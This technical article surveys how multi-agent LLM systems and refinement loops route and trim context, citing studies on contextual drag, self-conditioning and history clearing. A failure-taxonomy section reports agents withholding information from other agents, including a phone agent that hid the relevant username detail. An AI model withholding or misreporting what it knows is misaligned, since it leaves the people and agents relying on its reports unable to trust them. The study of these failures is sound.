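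The messages travelled as follows:

1. The application published the task to both agents. The reviewer's program had no procedure for this type of message, so it ignored it.
2. The coder's program called the model, extracted the code from the answer and published a review request. The request contained the task, the code and the coder's full answer, including its thoughts.
3. The reviewer's program put the task and the code into a prompt, leaving out the thoughts, and published the model's review.
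4. The coder's program added the review to its history and sent the whole history to the model. It then published a second review request.
5. The reviewer's program built a new prompt from the task, the new code and its previous review. The model approved the code, and the coder's program published the final result.

Delivering a message to an agent is therefore different from including it in the model's input. Both programs received every published message, but the reviewer's model received only the parts that its program put into the prompt.

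The coder sends its whole stored history, so a third round would have started with about 690 input tokens. The reviewer's program stores every request and review but sends only the new code and the previous review. Like the critic in Self-Refine, the reviewer therefore can't tell whether the draft has got worse, and it may miss an old fault that returns. A list of all past complaints, each marked as fixed or open, could catch such faults with few extra tokens.

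The example has no limit on the number of rounds. If the reviewer never approves, the coder's history keeps growing until something fails.

The second draft wasn't clearly an improvement. The first function could add up the list [2, 4.0], but the revised one rejects it because 4.0 isn't stored as an integer. The reviewer proposed that restriction, not the user. The reviewer was then instructed in its second prompt to check whether the coder had addressed the previous feedback, and it approved the code partly for that reason. A reviewer that receives its own earlier suggestions may start to treat them as requirements, so the prompt should keep them separate from the user's requirements.

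### Whether the reviewer should see the coder's reasoning

A developer could add the coder's thoughts to the reviewer's prompt with one line of code. In the first round, the coder wrote that the function should handle an empty list and a list with no even numbers. The reviewer could then check whether the code did what the coder intended, and might understand an unusual choice that would otherwise look like a mistake.

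A reviewer that reads the coder's messages may accept the coder's account instead of checking the code. In the second round, the coder wrote that the new checks would handle unexpected inputs "gracefully". A reviewer that reads this first may be less likely to ask whether the function should reject those inputs. A reviewer given only the code has to work out what the function does. This fits the evidence that reviewers find more errors in a new session.

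A sensible compromise is for the reviewer to assess the code before seeing the coder's reasoning, then withdraw any complaints based on a misunderstanding. This requires an extra call. The thoughts in this example are ordinary text that the coder was instructed to write. With Claude's reasoning blocks, a framework could pass on a summary at most.

### The dispute over dividing work

In June 2025, Anthropic and Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, published apparently opposite advice about dividing a task among agents.

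In Anthropic's Research feature, a lead agent plans a search and starts three to five subagents at once. Each subagent has its own context and returns its findings to the lead agent. On Anthropic's internal test, Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The subagents split up the companies and found the answer, while the single agent searched them one after another and failed.

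Part of the gain probably came from using more tokens. According to Anthropic, agents typically use about four times as many tokens as chats, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. In its analysis of BrowseComp, the web-search test described earlier, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. The internal test therefore doesn't show how well a single agent would do with the same number of tokens. Separate histories appear to save tokens in the table above because the amount of work is fixed. In practice, developers use subagents to do more work, so total token use can still rise.

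The lead agent's early briefs lacked detail. When it told subagents only to research the semiconductor shortage, one looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic then had the lead give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits. The lead still couldn't redirect a subagent while it was working, and subagents couldn't coordinate with each other.

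Cognition's essay "Don't Build Multi-Agents" argues that a better brief isn't enough, and that agents should share their full histories, not just messages. In its example, subagents build parts of a *Flappy Bird* clone. One makes a background that looks like *Super Mario Bros.*, another makes a bird in a different style that moves the wrong way, and the lead agent has to combine them. Each subagent made reasonable choices that nobody had written down, and neither knew about the other's. The essay concludes that the simplest way to share full histories is to use one agent with one continuous history. For very long tasks, it suggests having a separate model compress that history.

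The two companies disagree less than the titles suggest. Anthropic wrote that multi-agent systems were a poor fit for work in which all agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other, and it put most coding in that group. Whether a task suits multiple agents depends mainly on whether one agent's choices affect what another should do. Agents can look up the board members of different companies separately, but an agent drawing a game's bird needs to know about the background another agent is drawing, because the two have to match.

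Anthropic and Cognition have both since kept separate contexts for searching. According to Agentic AI's summary, *Anthropic Context Engineering*, Anthropic's later guidance still recommends subagents, which may use tens of thousands of tokens and usually return 1,000 to 2,000. In October 2025 Cognition released SWE-grep, a family of models for a subagent that finds relevant code for the main agent. This is consistent with Cognition's essay, since a subagent that only searches makes few choices that could conflict with the main agent's.

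By this test, one agent should usually do all the drafting in a refinement loop, because each draft depends on the choices made in the previous one. If three subagents each wrote part of the hospital announcement from the earlier example, all three could obey the 400-word limit and together produce 1,200 words. Checking facts or looking for customer names is easier to give to separate agents, because they return findings and don't change the text.

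The main weakness of this arrangement is that subagents compress what they read. If a subagent reads 50,000 tokens and returns 1,500, the lead receives 3% as much text and can't tell what is missing. Saving the sources to a file lets the lead or the writer check a doubtful finding.

### How often agents lose or withhold information

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) sorts the failures in 1,642 runs from seven multi-agent systems into 14 types. OpenAI's o1 labelled most of the runs, after the researchers had checked its labels against those of human experts. The table lists the types most closely related to routing.

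| Type of failure | Share of all labelled failures |
|---|---:|
| Repeating finished steps | 15.7% |
| Acting against its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Disobeying the task | 11.8% |
| Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| Losing conversation history | 2.8% |
| Restarting the conversation unexpectedly | 2.2% |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| Withholding information | 0.85% |

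Lost history and withheld information together make up less than 4% of failures. The 14 figures add up to about 100%, so they are shares of failures, not of runs. The figure for withholding is uncertain, because a diagram elsewhere in the paper, showing how the researchers developed their categories, gives 6.0% for withholding and 2.4% for lost history.

Routing may matter more often than the low figures suggest, because the labels mostly describe symptoms. "Losing conversation history" covers only cases where an agent unexpectedly goes back to an earlier point in the conversation. A failure may count as disobeying the task when the agent never received a requirement, or as repetition when it lost the record of a finished step. Cemri and colleagues point out that withholding information, ignoring input and managing context poorly can look alike.

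In one example, a supervisor told an agent that operates a phone app to log in with an email address. The app's documentation, which only the phone agent had read, stated that the username was the phone number. The phone agent tried the email address anyway, then reported that the login details were wrong and asked for the correct ones, without mentioning the phone number. The logins kept failing, and the task failed. With a shared transcript, the supervisor might have noticed the mistake. A subagent could also avoid it by returning the relevant line of the documentation with every error.

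The study also supports giving a checker the original task. Many of the existing checkers did little more than confirm that a program compiled. The success rate of ChatDev, a system of agents that write software together, rose by 15.6% when the researchers added a check against the user's overall objective. The models were mostly from 2024 and early 2025, so current rates may be quite different.

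Withholding can be much more common when agents start with different information. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) applied the same 14 types to conversations between small models and found withholding in 18.5% of conversations before training and 18.7% afterwards, although the agents became less likely to ignore each other. These are shares of conversations, so they aren't comparable with the 0.85%.

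Separate contexts may also replace some failures with others. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists failures such as delegating work without integrating the results. It says that lost history, restarts and repeated steps don't arise when each agent has its own context, because they require a shared process. This seems too strong, because an agent can still lose part of its private history to trimming or compaction.

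### Kimi's swarm compared with discarding the history

Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5 can divide a task among as many as 100 subagents. Kimi Team (2026), in *Kimi K2.5*, trained the lead agent to decide when to do so, and left the subagents unchanged during that training. A wrong final answer doesn't reveal which agent was at fault, so training all of them together would have been unstable. The lead's reward was

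*λ₁ r*(parallel) + *λ₂ r*(finish) + *r*(performance)

The first term rewards starting subagents, because the lead otherwise tends to do everything itself. The second rewards completed subtasks, so that the lead doesn't start many pointless ones. The third depends on the quality of the result. Both *λ* weights shrink to zero during training, leaving only the third term.

The training also limits "critical steps", which count the lead's steps plus those of the longest-running subagent in each group. If the lead takes one step to start three subagents that need 10, 12 and 30 steps, the total is 53 but the critical count is 31. Splitting the 30-step job between two subagents that take 15 steps each cuts the critical count to 16 but leaves the total at 53, so the limit encourages speed without doing much to save tokens.

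The *Kimi K2.5* model card gives these scores for BrowseComp and for WideSearch, a test of collecting many items from the web:

| Method | BrowseComp | WideSearch |
|---|---:|---:|
| Single agent | 60.6 | 72.7 |
| Single agent with context management | 74.9 | Not given |
| Swarm | 78.4 | 79.0 |

In reading notes on the report, jianyuh (2026) identifies the context-management method that Moonshot compared with the swarm as "Discard-all". *AgentSwing* (2026) defines Discard-all as restarting the agent from the user's prompt alone, which resembles the method in DeepSeek's test. This isn't compaction, so the results don't show whether a swarm does better than a good summary.

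On BrowseComp, a single agent got most of the benefit by discarding the history, which raised the score by 14.3 points. The swarm added another 3.5. However, the swarm's lead agent had special training, and the scores don't come with token counts, so even the 3.5 points may not be due to separate contexts.

The swarm's clearer advantage is speed. Moonshot reports that it finished wide searches up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. But running more subagents at once doesn't guarantee a greater speedup. In *SwarmBench* (2026), Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. The paper's explanation is that dividing the work well matters more than the number of agents. A refinement loop has little to gain from running agents in parallel, because a revision can't start until the feedback arrives.

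### Three limits for each agent in OptiMAS

Separate contexts can still fill up, so each agent needs its own rules for shortening its history. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OptiMAS*, describe a system that designs teams of agents automatically. A parent agent delegates through a tool call, and the subagent returns only its solution. Before each step, the framework compares the length of an agent's history with three limits:

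1. Above the force limit, a model summarises the middle of the history. The system prompt, the task and the latest round stay word for word. The summary has to include failed approaches and their causes.
2. If the history is still above the hard limit, the framework takes away every tool except two. The agent can submit its answer, or summarise its progress and start a new phase.
3. Above the soft limit, the framework only warns the agent and suggests starting a new phase.

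An agent can start a new phase at any time. When it does, the framework clears its history. The new context contains the agent's progress report, its list of remaining tasks and a model-written summary of the previous phase.

| Model | Soft limit | Hard limit | Force limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5-Nano | 126,000 | 127,000 | 128,000 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 260,000 | 261,000 | 262,000 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 970,000 | 980,000 | 990,000 |

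Warning the agent first is sound, but these limits are probably too close together. With GPT-5-Nano, a single tool output can be 20,000 characters, or about 6,700 tokens by the paper's estimate. That could take an agent from below the soft limit to above the force limit without any warning. The same is true of the other two models. Cheng and colleagues didn't test the scheme separately, so its effect on the results is unknown.

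The fallback could also lose the task. If the summarising model repeatedly fails, the framework keeps only the system prompt and as many recent messages as fit into 70% of the hard limit. In the standard setup, the task is in the first user message, which is dropped first. The risk is greater for a subagent because it doesn't have the parent's conversation, and its brief may be its only copy of the task. The framework should always keep the first user message, as it does when the summary succeeds.

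## How failed attempts in the history bias the next one

A program that asks a model to revise its work usually includes the failed attempt in the prompt. The model may learn from the mistake, but it may also copy the approach that caused it. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) named and measured the second effect. Contextual drag means that a failed attempt in the context makes similar errors more likely in the next attempt.

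### A clean start compared with a wrong draft

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 reasoning models on eight tasks: four sets of competition maths problems, two sets of multiple-choice questions, a test of reasoning about code, and an arithmetic puzzle. The three commercial models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro) took only the competition maths. Each model answered each of its questions 16 times with no draft in the prompt, 16 times with one wrong draft and 16 times with two. Models given a draft were instructed to check it step by step, state whether it was correct and then write a full solution, reusing any sound ideas.

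The researchers wanted realistic drafts and problems that were neither too easy nor too hard. For each task, they took the three open models with the best scores and kept only the questions that these models had answered correctly at least twice and wrongly at least twice. This left 10 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, an American high-school maths competition. The wrong answers became the drafts. Another attempt is most likely to change the result on these problems, so they suit a study of refinement, but the average effect across a whole benchmark would probably be smaller.

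| Model, on AIME 2024 | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 17.5% | 21.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3% | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8% | 67.5% | 63.1% |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 88.1% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 98.8% | 95.0% |

Most of the open models lost 10 to 20 points on maths. Those results come from only ten problems, but GPT-OSS-20B also fell from 78.3% to 41.6% on 653 arithmetic puzzles. Sampling more answers didn't prevent the drop. On AIME 2024, GPT-OSS-20B's chance of getting at least one of five answers right fell from 83.1% to 40.0%.

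Much of GPT-OSS-20B's drop in maths scores came from the instruction to check the draft. Without that instruction, it scored 41.3% on AIME 2024, which was 10.6 points below its score with no draft. With the instruction, it scored 34.4 points below. The other three maths sets showed the same pattern. But on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, removing the instruction lowered Nemotron-32B's score from 49.4% to 39.4%. Developers should therefore test a refinement prompt both with and without a checking step.

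With one draft on AIME 2024, GPT-5 got one fewer answer right out of 160, and Gemini 3 Pro lost nothing. This suggests that stronger models resist contextual drag better but are not immune, since GPT-5 lost about 6 points on AIME 2025 and on a 2025 problem set from another competition, HMMT. Gemini 3 Pro lost about 4 points on AIME 2025, but its three scores there are the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's in the paper, which may be a copying error.

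The test was also easier for the commercial models than a real refinement loop would be. The drafts came from weaker models, on problems chosen to be moderately hard for those models. GPT-5 could probably solve most of these problems without help and recognise the mistakes in the drafts. In a real loop, it would have to revise its own mistakes on problems it finds hard.

### Tree distance in the Game of 24

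Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24 to test whether models copy the structure of a wrong draft. The player gets four whole numbers from 1 to 13 and must make 24 using each number once, with only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Every answer can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the ends of the branches and the operations where branches join.

The tree edit distance between two answers is the smallest number of node insertions, deletions and relabelings that turns one answer's tree into the other's. Given the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, a wrong draft might be ((1 + 2) × 3) × 4, which equals 36.

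| New answer | Changes from the draft | Distance |
|---|---|---:|
| ((1 + 2) + 3) × 4 = 24 | Relabel one multiplication as addition | 1 |
| (1 + 3) × (2 + 4) = 24 | Delete a multiplication, insert an addition, relabel the 2 as 3 and the 3 as 2 | 4 |

A short distance means only that the model kept most of the draft's structure. It isn't a fault in itself, since both new answers are correct.

After seeing a wrong draft, models wrote answers that were closer to that draft than the answers they wrote from a clean start. This was still true when Cheng and colleagues removed the instruction that allowed models to reuse sound ideas, so that instruction alone doesn't explain the similarity. Accuracy also fell, so the models were often keeping the parts of the draft's structure that made it wrong.

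### Labelling the draft as wrong

Cheng and colleagues tested whether models repeat errors only because they fail to detect them. The prompt stated repeatedly that the draft's final answer was incorrect and must not be copied.

| Model and task | No draft | Wrong draft | Wrong draft with label |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS-20B, AIME 2024 | 51.9% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2024 | 66.3% | 43.8% | 25.0% |
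| Nemotron-32B, AIME 2024 | 83.8% | 67.5% | 76.9% |
| Nemotron-32B, GPQA | 66.8% | 49.4% | 64.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Game of 24 | 78.3% | 41.6% | 74.4% |

Cheng and colleagues correctly conclude that labelling a draft as wrong isn't enough, but the label often recovered much of the loss. The main exceptions were the two GPT-OSS models on maths. On MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge test, most models did better with a labelled wrong draft than with no draft. The questions are multiple choice, so the label rules out one option.

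In runs where the model itself had judged an unlabelled draft incorrect, Nemotron-7B scored 76.0% on AIME 2024, above its 67.5% from a clean start, while GPT-OSS-20B scored only 28.5%. Nemotron's gain may be partly a selection effect, because a model is more likely to spot the error on a problem it can solve. The same effect should have helped GPT-OSS-20B, so its low score is better evidence that recognising an error doesn't always prevent a model from repeating it.

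### Why refinement can do worse than voting

When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answers, its accuracy gradually declined. Its accuracy improved steadily under majority voting, in which the model solves a problem several times independently and the program picks the most common answer.

The paper's other results help explain the decline. On AIME 2024, the model scored 73.1% when the draft was correct, so a correct draft gained 21 points over a clean start while a wrong one lost 34. Suppose *a* is the share of current drafts that are correct, *T* is the accuracy after a correct draft, and *F* is the accuracy after a wrong one. The expected share after another round is

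*aT* + (1 − *a*)*F*

With *a* = 51.9%, *T* = 73.1% and *F* = 17.5%, one round of revision lowers accuracy to 46.4%, a second lowers it to 43.3%, and it eventually settles at about 39%. About 62% of the drafts would have to be correct for a revision to match the 51.9% from a clean start. The calculation is rough because it assumes that *T* and *F* are the same for every problem and every round.

A reliable checker would stop the loop once a draft was correct, so the model could not turn a correct answer into a wrong one. But every remaining revision would then start from a wrong draft, the case in which this model did worst. Starting over without the failed draft might still be better, although the model would score below 51.9% on problems it had already failed once.

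### Rewriting the draft or retraining the model

Cheng and colleagues tried two ways of cleaning up a wrong draft before the model used it. In the first, the model corrected the draft and then solved the problem with the corrected version in its prompt. In the second, it wrote a general strategy without seeing the draft, kept only the steps of the draft that fitted the strategy, and then solved the problem.

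Both methods brought GPT-OSS-20B back to 52% or 53% on AIME 2024, about the same as the 51.9% it scored from a clean start, which takes one call instead of two or three. Filtering was more useful on HMMT 2025, where Nemotron-32B scored 92.0% with it and 80.4% from a clean start. Either the wrong drafts contained useful steps or the extra planning helped. Correcting the draft sometimes lowered the score. On GPQA, Qwen3-32B scored 34.2% with the original wrong draft but 27.0% with the corrected one, possibly because the model repeated the error while correcting it.

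The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 80,000 examples. In half of them, the draft was correct and the model reused its answer. In the other half, the model found an error and then solved the problem as if it had never seen the draft. When given a wrong draft, the trained model scored 40.6% on AIME 2024, up from 17.5%, but it gained only 2 to 7 points on the other maths sets.

The training also made the model much worse at using a correct draft. When the draft was correct, the model's score fell from 73.1% to 50.6% on AIME 2024, and by 25 to 28 points on the other sets. By the formula above, the first revision would score 45.8% on AIME 2024, slightly less than the 46.4% before training. On the other three sets, the training would do more harm than good unless most of the drafts were wrong.

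### Models that err more after their own errors

Errors can also build up over a long series of small steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number. Each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers then wrote artificial histories in which a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100.

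The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Their explanation is that models learn in training to write a likely continuation of the text, and after many errors another error is a likely continuation. The length of the history can't explain the effect, because they compared the same turn each time. A single wrong total carried forward can't explain it either, because they counted an answer as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even when that total was wrong.

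Errors in the history also made larger models less accurate. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but got worse as the share of errors rose. Prompting models to check their own answers helped only partly, while removing the earlier history reduced the effect.

Turning on reasoning solved the problem in this test. Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. This seems to conflict with the results on contextual drag, since all the models there also reasoned. A likely reason is that the Qwen3 models didn't refer back to their earlier answers while reasoning, whereas Cheng and colleagues instructed models to examine the draft. A refinement loop also directs the model to the draft, so reasoning may offer less protection there.

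Later work suggests that errors in the history carry forward and that reminders can correct some of them. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B number a long series of records with reasoning turned off. When Serval added 10 to one of the model's earlier counts, all 20 runs continued from the wrong number, and none had corrected it 16 to 20 steps later. With a reminder of the correct count before each message, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps. A refinement loop could similarly use code to supply the word count or round number, so that the model doesn't copy an old one.

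Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, found large effects in stronger models. They placed a wrong answer in the conversation, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier answer, and left it uncorrected. Performance fell by 38% on maths and 40% on coding for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 5 points with one wrong draft on AIME 2024, perhaps because it was instructed there to check the draft first. Nam and colleagues also found that repeating a mistake five times did more harm than including it once. A full-history loop similarly repeats a mistake when it keeps several drafts with the same fault.

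A correct answer can also limit the variety of later attempts. When Nam and colleagues gave models a working program as an example, the models tended to repeat its approach even though others were possible. This matters when a loop is meant to improve on a solution that already works. Training on histories with artificial mistakes improved models' performance in bad contexts by 43% to 60% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning.

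### Earlier answers in real conversations

The experiments above put mistakes in the context deliberately. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) examined real conversations between people and chatbots instead. Four models, including GPT-5.2, answered the users' later messages with either the full history or a shorter version in context, and GPT-5 judged which answer was better.

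| What the model received besides the current message | Result compared with the full history |
|---|---|
| Earlier user messages and a one-sentence summary of each answer | Often better |
| The latest exchange | Often about as good |
| Earlier user messages | Slightly lower quality, equally on topic |
| Nothing | Much worse |

The first two versions used about one eighth of the context. They worked largely because 36.4% of the later messages made sense on their own and many others referred only to the latest exchange. With the full history, models also tended to repeat old material. Summaries made the median answer about 25% shorter.

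Huang and colleagues use the term context pollution for errors, false facts or habits of style that spread from a model's earlier answers to later ones. In one conversation, the user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for simplifying complex data, and later asked to switch to another method, t-SNE. The model carried over a distance setting from the UMAP code, which caused a bug. Without the earlier answer in the context, it wrote correct code.

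Claude Haiku 4.5, the judge, found context pollution in 104 of 729 GPT-5.2 answers (14.3%) and in 59 of 150 conversations. In its most common form, the model repeated the content or style of an earlier answer after the user had asked for something else.

To rule out length as the cause, the researchers took 96 polluted answers, replaced the earlier model answers in those conversations with unrelated text of the same length, and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The judge found no pollution in any of the new answers. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because unrelated text contains little that a model is likely to reuse. The researchers also don't report in how many cases the pollution would have disappeared if the model had answered again with the original history.

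They then repeated the experiment by Laban and colleagues in which a model receives a maths problem in pieces. Removing the model's earlier answers partly restored its accuracy. This supports the explanation that models hold on to guesses made before they had all the facts.

The eightfold saving may not carry over to refinement loops. Huang and colleagues note that conversations with repeated requests for fixes depend more on earlier answers than separate questions do. In their comparison, the version that keeps only the latest exchange is closest to a refinement loop, because it keeps the latest draft. They also trained a filter to decide, for each message, whether to include the model's earlier answers. It kept over 99% of the full history's performance but still used 87% of the tokens.

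### The information in a failed draft

In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) gave Qwen2.5-Coder models up to eight retries on 378 Python tasks and varied what each retry prompt contained. For small models writing short programs, including the failed drafts did more harm than good. The main objection to removing drafts is that they contain useful information. A draft may be mostly right, and a record of its failure might stop the model from trying the same thing again.

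| Retry prompt | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Task only | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Task, failed program and a notice that it is wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Task, failed program and test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with an instruction to diagnose the failure first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

Showing models the test output made no measurable difference compared with telling them only that the program was wrong. Models that could see their failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when they saw only the task. Seeing the failed program did less harm to models whose first attempts were better, and the differences for the 7B model could be due to chance. Stronger models may therefore lose little by keeping the draft. The programs were also short functions that a model can easily rewrite. Starting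 again on a large program or a long report would throw away far more good work.

Replacing a failed attempt with a description of the failure may keep the useful information while making the model less likely to repeat the attempt. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) studied tool calls by models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. Among four candidate calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 afterwards. Most of the increase (83%) came from having the text of the call in the context, regardless of the tool's response. Replacing the call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the increase, while an instruction not to repeat the call didn't help.

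In Gumaan's test, deleting the attempt and retrying produced the most exact repeats. The model chose its most likely output each time, so the same prompt gave the same result. Verma's retries also reused the same prompt but did well because they used random sampling.

Gumaan made the failed calls by altering correct ones, so they were mostly mistakes the models were unlikely to make themselves. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) also looked at moves models had chosen in free play. There, keeping the failed move in the history led to fewer repeats than deleting it, though many repeats remained. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but from only 47.5% of those of a different type. They may have learned from the first error, or some types of error may be easier to recover from.

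The case for keeping a record is strongest when the failed attempt has changed something outside the conversation. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) used planning tasks in which an agent had saved a wrong entry, such as the wrong meal in a weekly plan. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then took over from 319 such points with different versions of the history, but the wrong entry stayed in the plan in every version.

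| Change to the history | Share of the next few entries the agent got right |
|---|---:|
| None | 50% |
| A neutral note added | 51% |
| A note added that identified the error and gave the correct entry | 66% |
| The wrong action rewritten as if the agent had saved the correct entry | 44% |

The last two versions both contained the correct entry, but the rewritten history made this part of the work look finished, so the agent had less reason to go back and fix it. The experiment doesn't show that a record of the error is enough, because the helpful note also supplied the answer, which a refinement loop usually doesn't have. The experiment also didn't test deleting the error without replacing it.

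This result limits where a framework can safely rewrite history. *ACR* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a controller that watches a conversation and, when errors start to reinforce each other, either cuts the history back to an earlier point or corrects false statements in place. In question answering, only the conversation text needs repair. With a coding agent, the framework also has to restore the edited files, as it does when it returns to an earlier checkpoint, or add a note describing their current contents.

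## Clearing the history between revisions and reviewing in a new session

If failed drafts make a model more likely to repeat the same errors (contextual drag), a program could remove the earlier rounds before each revision. When researchers did this with small models that had started repeating themselves, the models wrote new drafts much more often but seldom completed the task. In a programming test, GPT-4 and GPT-5 solved slightly more problems when the history was kept. A program can also keep the writer's history and review the draft in a new session, though the measured benefit is small and uncertain.

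### A test with complete and correct feedback

A revision can fail because the feedback is wrong or because the model doesn't act on it properly. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, ruled out wrong feedback by having a program check each draft and report everything still wrong with it. The same program decided whether the draft passed. They used 480 tasks of each of three kinds:

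- Exact-length tasks ask for a text with a set number of words that includes certain words or phrases.
- Lexical tasks ask for particular words anywhere in the text, at set positions or at the ends of sentences.
- Compositional tasks ask for a set number of sentences and either forbid certain words or limit the length of each sentence.

Each of 19 models wrote a first draft and revised it up to eight times. The next draft depended on four inputs:

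*yₜ₊₁* = *M*(*x*, *yₜ*, *vₜ*, *hₜ*)

Here *x* is the task, *yₜ* is the current draft, *vₜ* is the checker's report on it, and *hₜ* is the history of earlier drafts and reports. The table shows the share of tasks that some of the models completed.

| Model | Exact length, first draft | Exact length, after 8 revisions | Lexical, after 8 | Compositional, after 8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
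| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 29.6% | 34.2% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.3% | 15.6% | 43.3% | 70.6% |
| GLM-4 9B | 0.2% | 10.4% | 26.3% | 62.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol failed only about 3 of its 1,440 tasks, and Claude Opus 5 failed about 15. Both had their earlier drafts in the context, which evidently did little harm. These failures were too few to test whether clearing the history would help, so the experiments on clearing used only models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

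An exact copy of an earlier draft appeared in 85% of failed exact-length runs, 79% of failed lexical runs and 90% of failed compositional runs. In each group, about half or more of the failures ended with three identical drafts. Among exact-length runs that were still failing after four revisions, those with more repeats were much less likely to succeed in the next four. This doesn't show that repetition causes failure, because a model may repeat a draft when it can't produce a better one.

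More revisions rarely helped. Jiang and colleagues continued 144 failed runs to 32 revisions, and only 12 succeeded, 10 of them with Llama. Another 19 stopped because their history had filled the context window.

### Clearing the history of stuck runs

To isolate the effect of the earlier rounds, Jiang and colleagues compared two versions of the same stuck run:

1. They found exact-length runs in which Llama 3.1 8B or GLM-4 9B had just repeated an earlier draft, at the third revision or later.
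2. They continued each run once with its full history, and once with only the task, the current draft and the checker's report.
3. Both versions used the same settings and had the same number of revisions left.

The sample contained 83 Llama runs, whose drafts were all too long, and 120 GLM runs, whose drafts were all too short. The table shows how much clearing the history changed each outcome, in percentage points.

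| Outcome | Llama 3.1 8B | GLM-4 9B |
|---|---:|---:|
| The next draft differs from every earlier one | +42.2 | +49.2 |
| The next edit changes the length in the right direction | +32.5 | +25.0 |
| The next draft is closer to the required length | +18.1 | +24.2 |
| A later draft repeats an earlier one | −33.7 | −27.5 |
| The run succeeds | +10.8 | +5.0 |

Clearing the history doubled Llama's successes from 9 to 18 and raised GLM's from 4 to 10, but most runs still failed. Even the gain for Llama is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval excludes zero, but a separate significance test gives *p* = 0.064.

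Many of these models can't carry out the correction they receive, and removing old drafts can't fix this because it also happens without them. In a separate test, Jiang and colleagues gave models a text and asked for a precise change in its length, with no earlier rounds in the context. Qwen3 8B left the word count unchanged about half the time, and Llama did so about 6% of the time.

The choice of model also mattered far more than the history. When Llama and Qwen3 14B revised the same 240 drafts, Llama completed 76% of the tasks and Qwen completed 17%.

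A smaller test with GLM varied how much history remained in 60 stuck runs on lexical and compositional tasks. The next draft was new in 10% of runs with the full history, 25% with the last two pairs of drafts and reports, 52% with only the last pair, and 67% after a full reset. In each condition, no more than 5% of runs succeeded.

### Mixed results in other models and tasks

Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison with 868 stuck runs from three other models and found that clearing the history sometimes made repetition worse. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

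| Model and requirement | New next draft, all runs | New next draft, without first-revision repeats | Final success, all runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2 9B, words at set positions | +17.8 | +25.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, words at sentence ends | −18.6 | −4.2 | +1.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B, sentence lengths | +33.3 | +33.3 | +2.2 |
| Qwen3 14B, words at set positions | +2.2 | +12.7 | +1.1 |
| Qwen3 14B, words at sentence ends | −25.0 | +5.6 | +6.2 |
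| Qwen3 14B, sentence lengths | −31.7 | +13.0 | +0.6 |
| Falcon-H1 7B, words at set positions | +36.0 | +37.6 | +0.9 |
| Falcon-H1 7B, words at sentence ends | −60.6 | −16.7 | −1.4 |
| Falcon-H1 7B, sentence lengths | +18.2 | +18.2 | +27.3 |

The last row covers only 11 runs, so its large gain in success means little. None of the other changes in success exceeds 6.2 points.

Much of the harm in the first column of figures comes from the way the test worked. These models always chose their most likely output, so the same prompt normally gave the same answer. When a model's first revision was an exact copy of its first draft, removing the history recreated the prompt that had produced the copy. The first revision was a copy in 209 of the 868 runs, and the model repeated the draft again in 199 of those. With the full history, the prompt was different because it contained an extra round.

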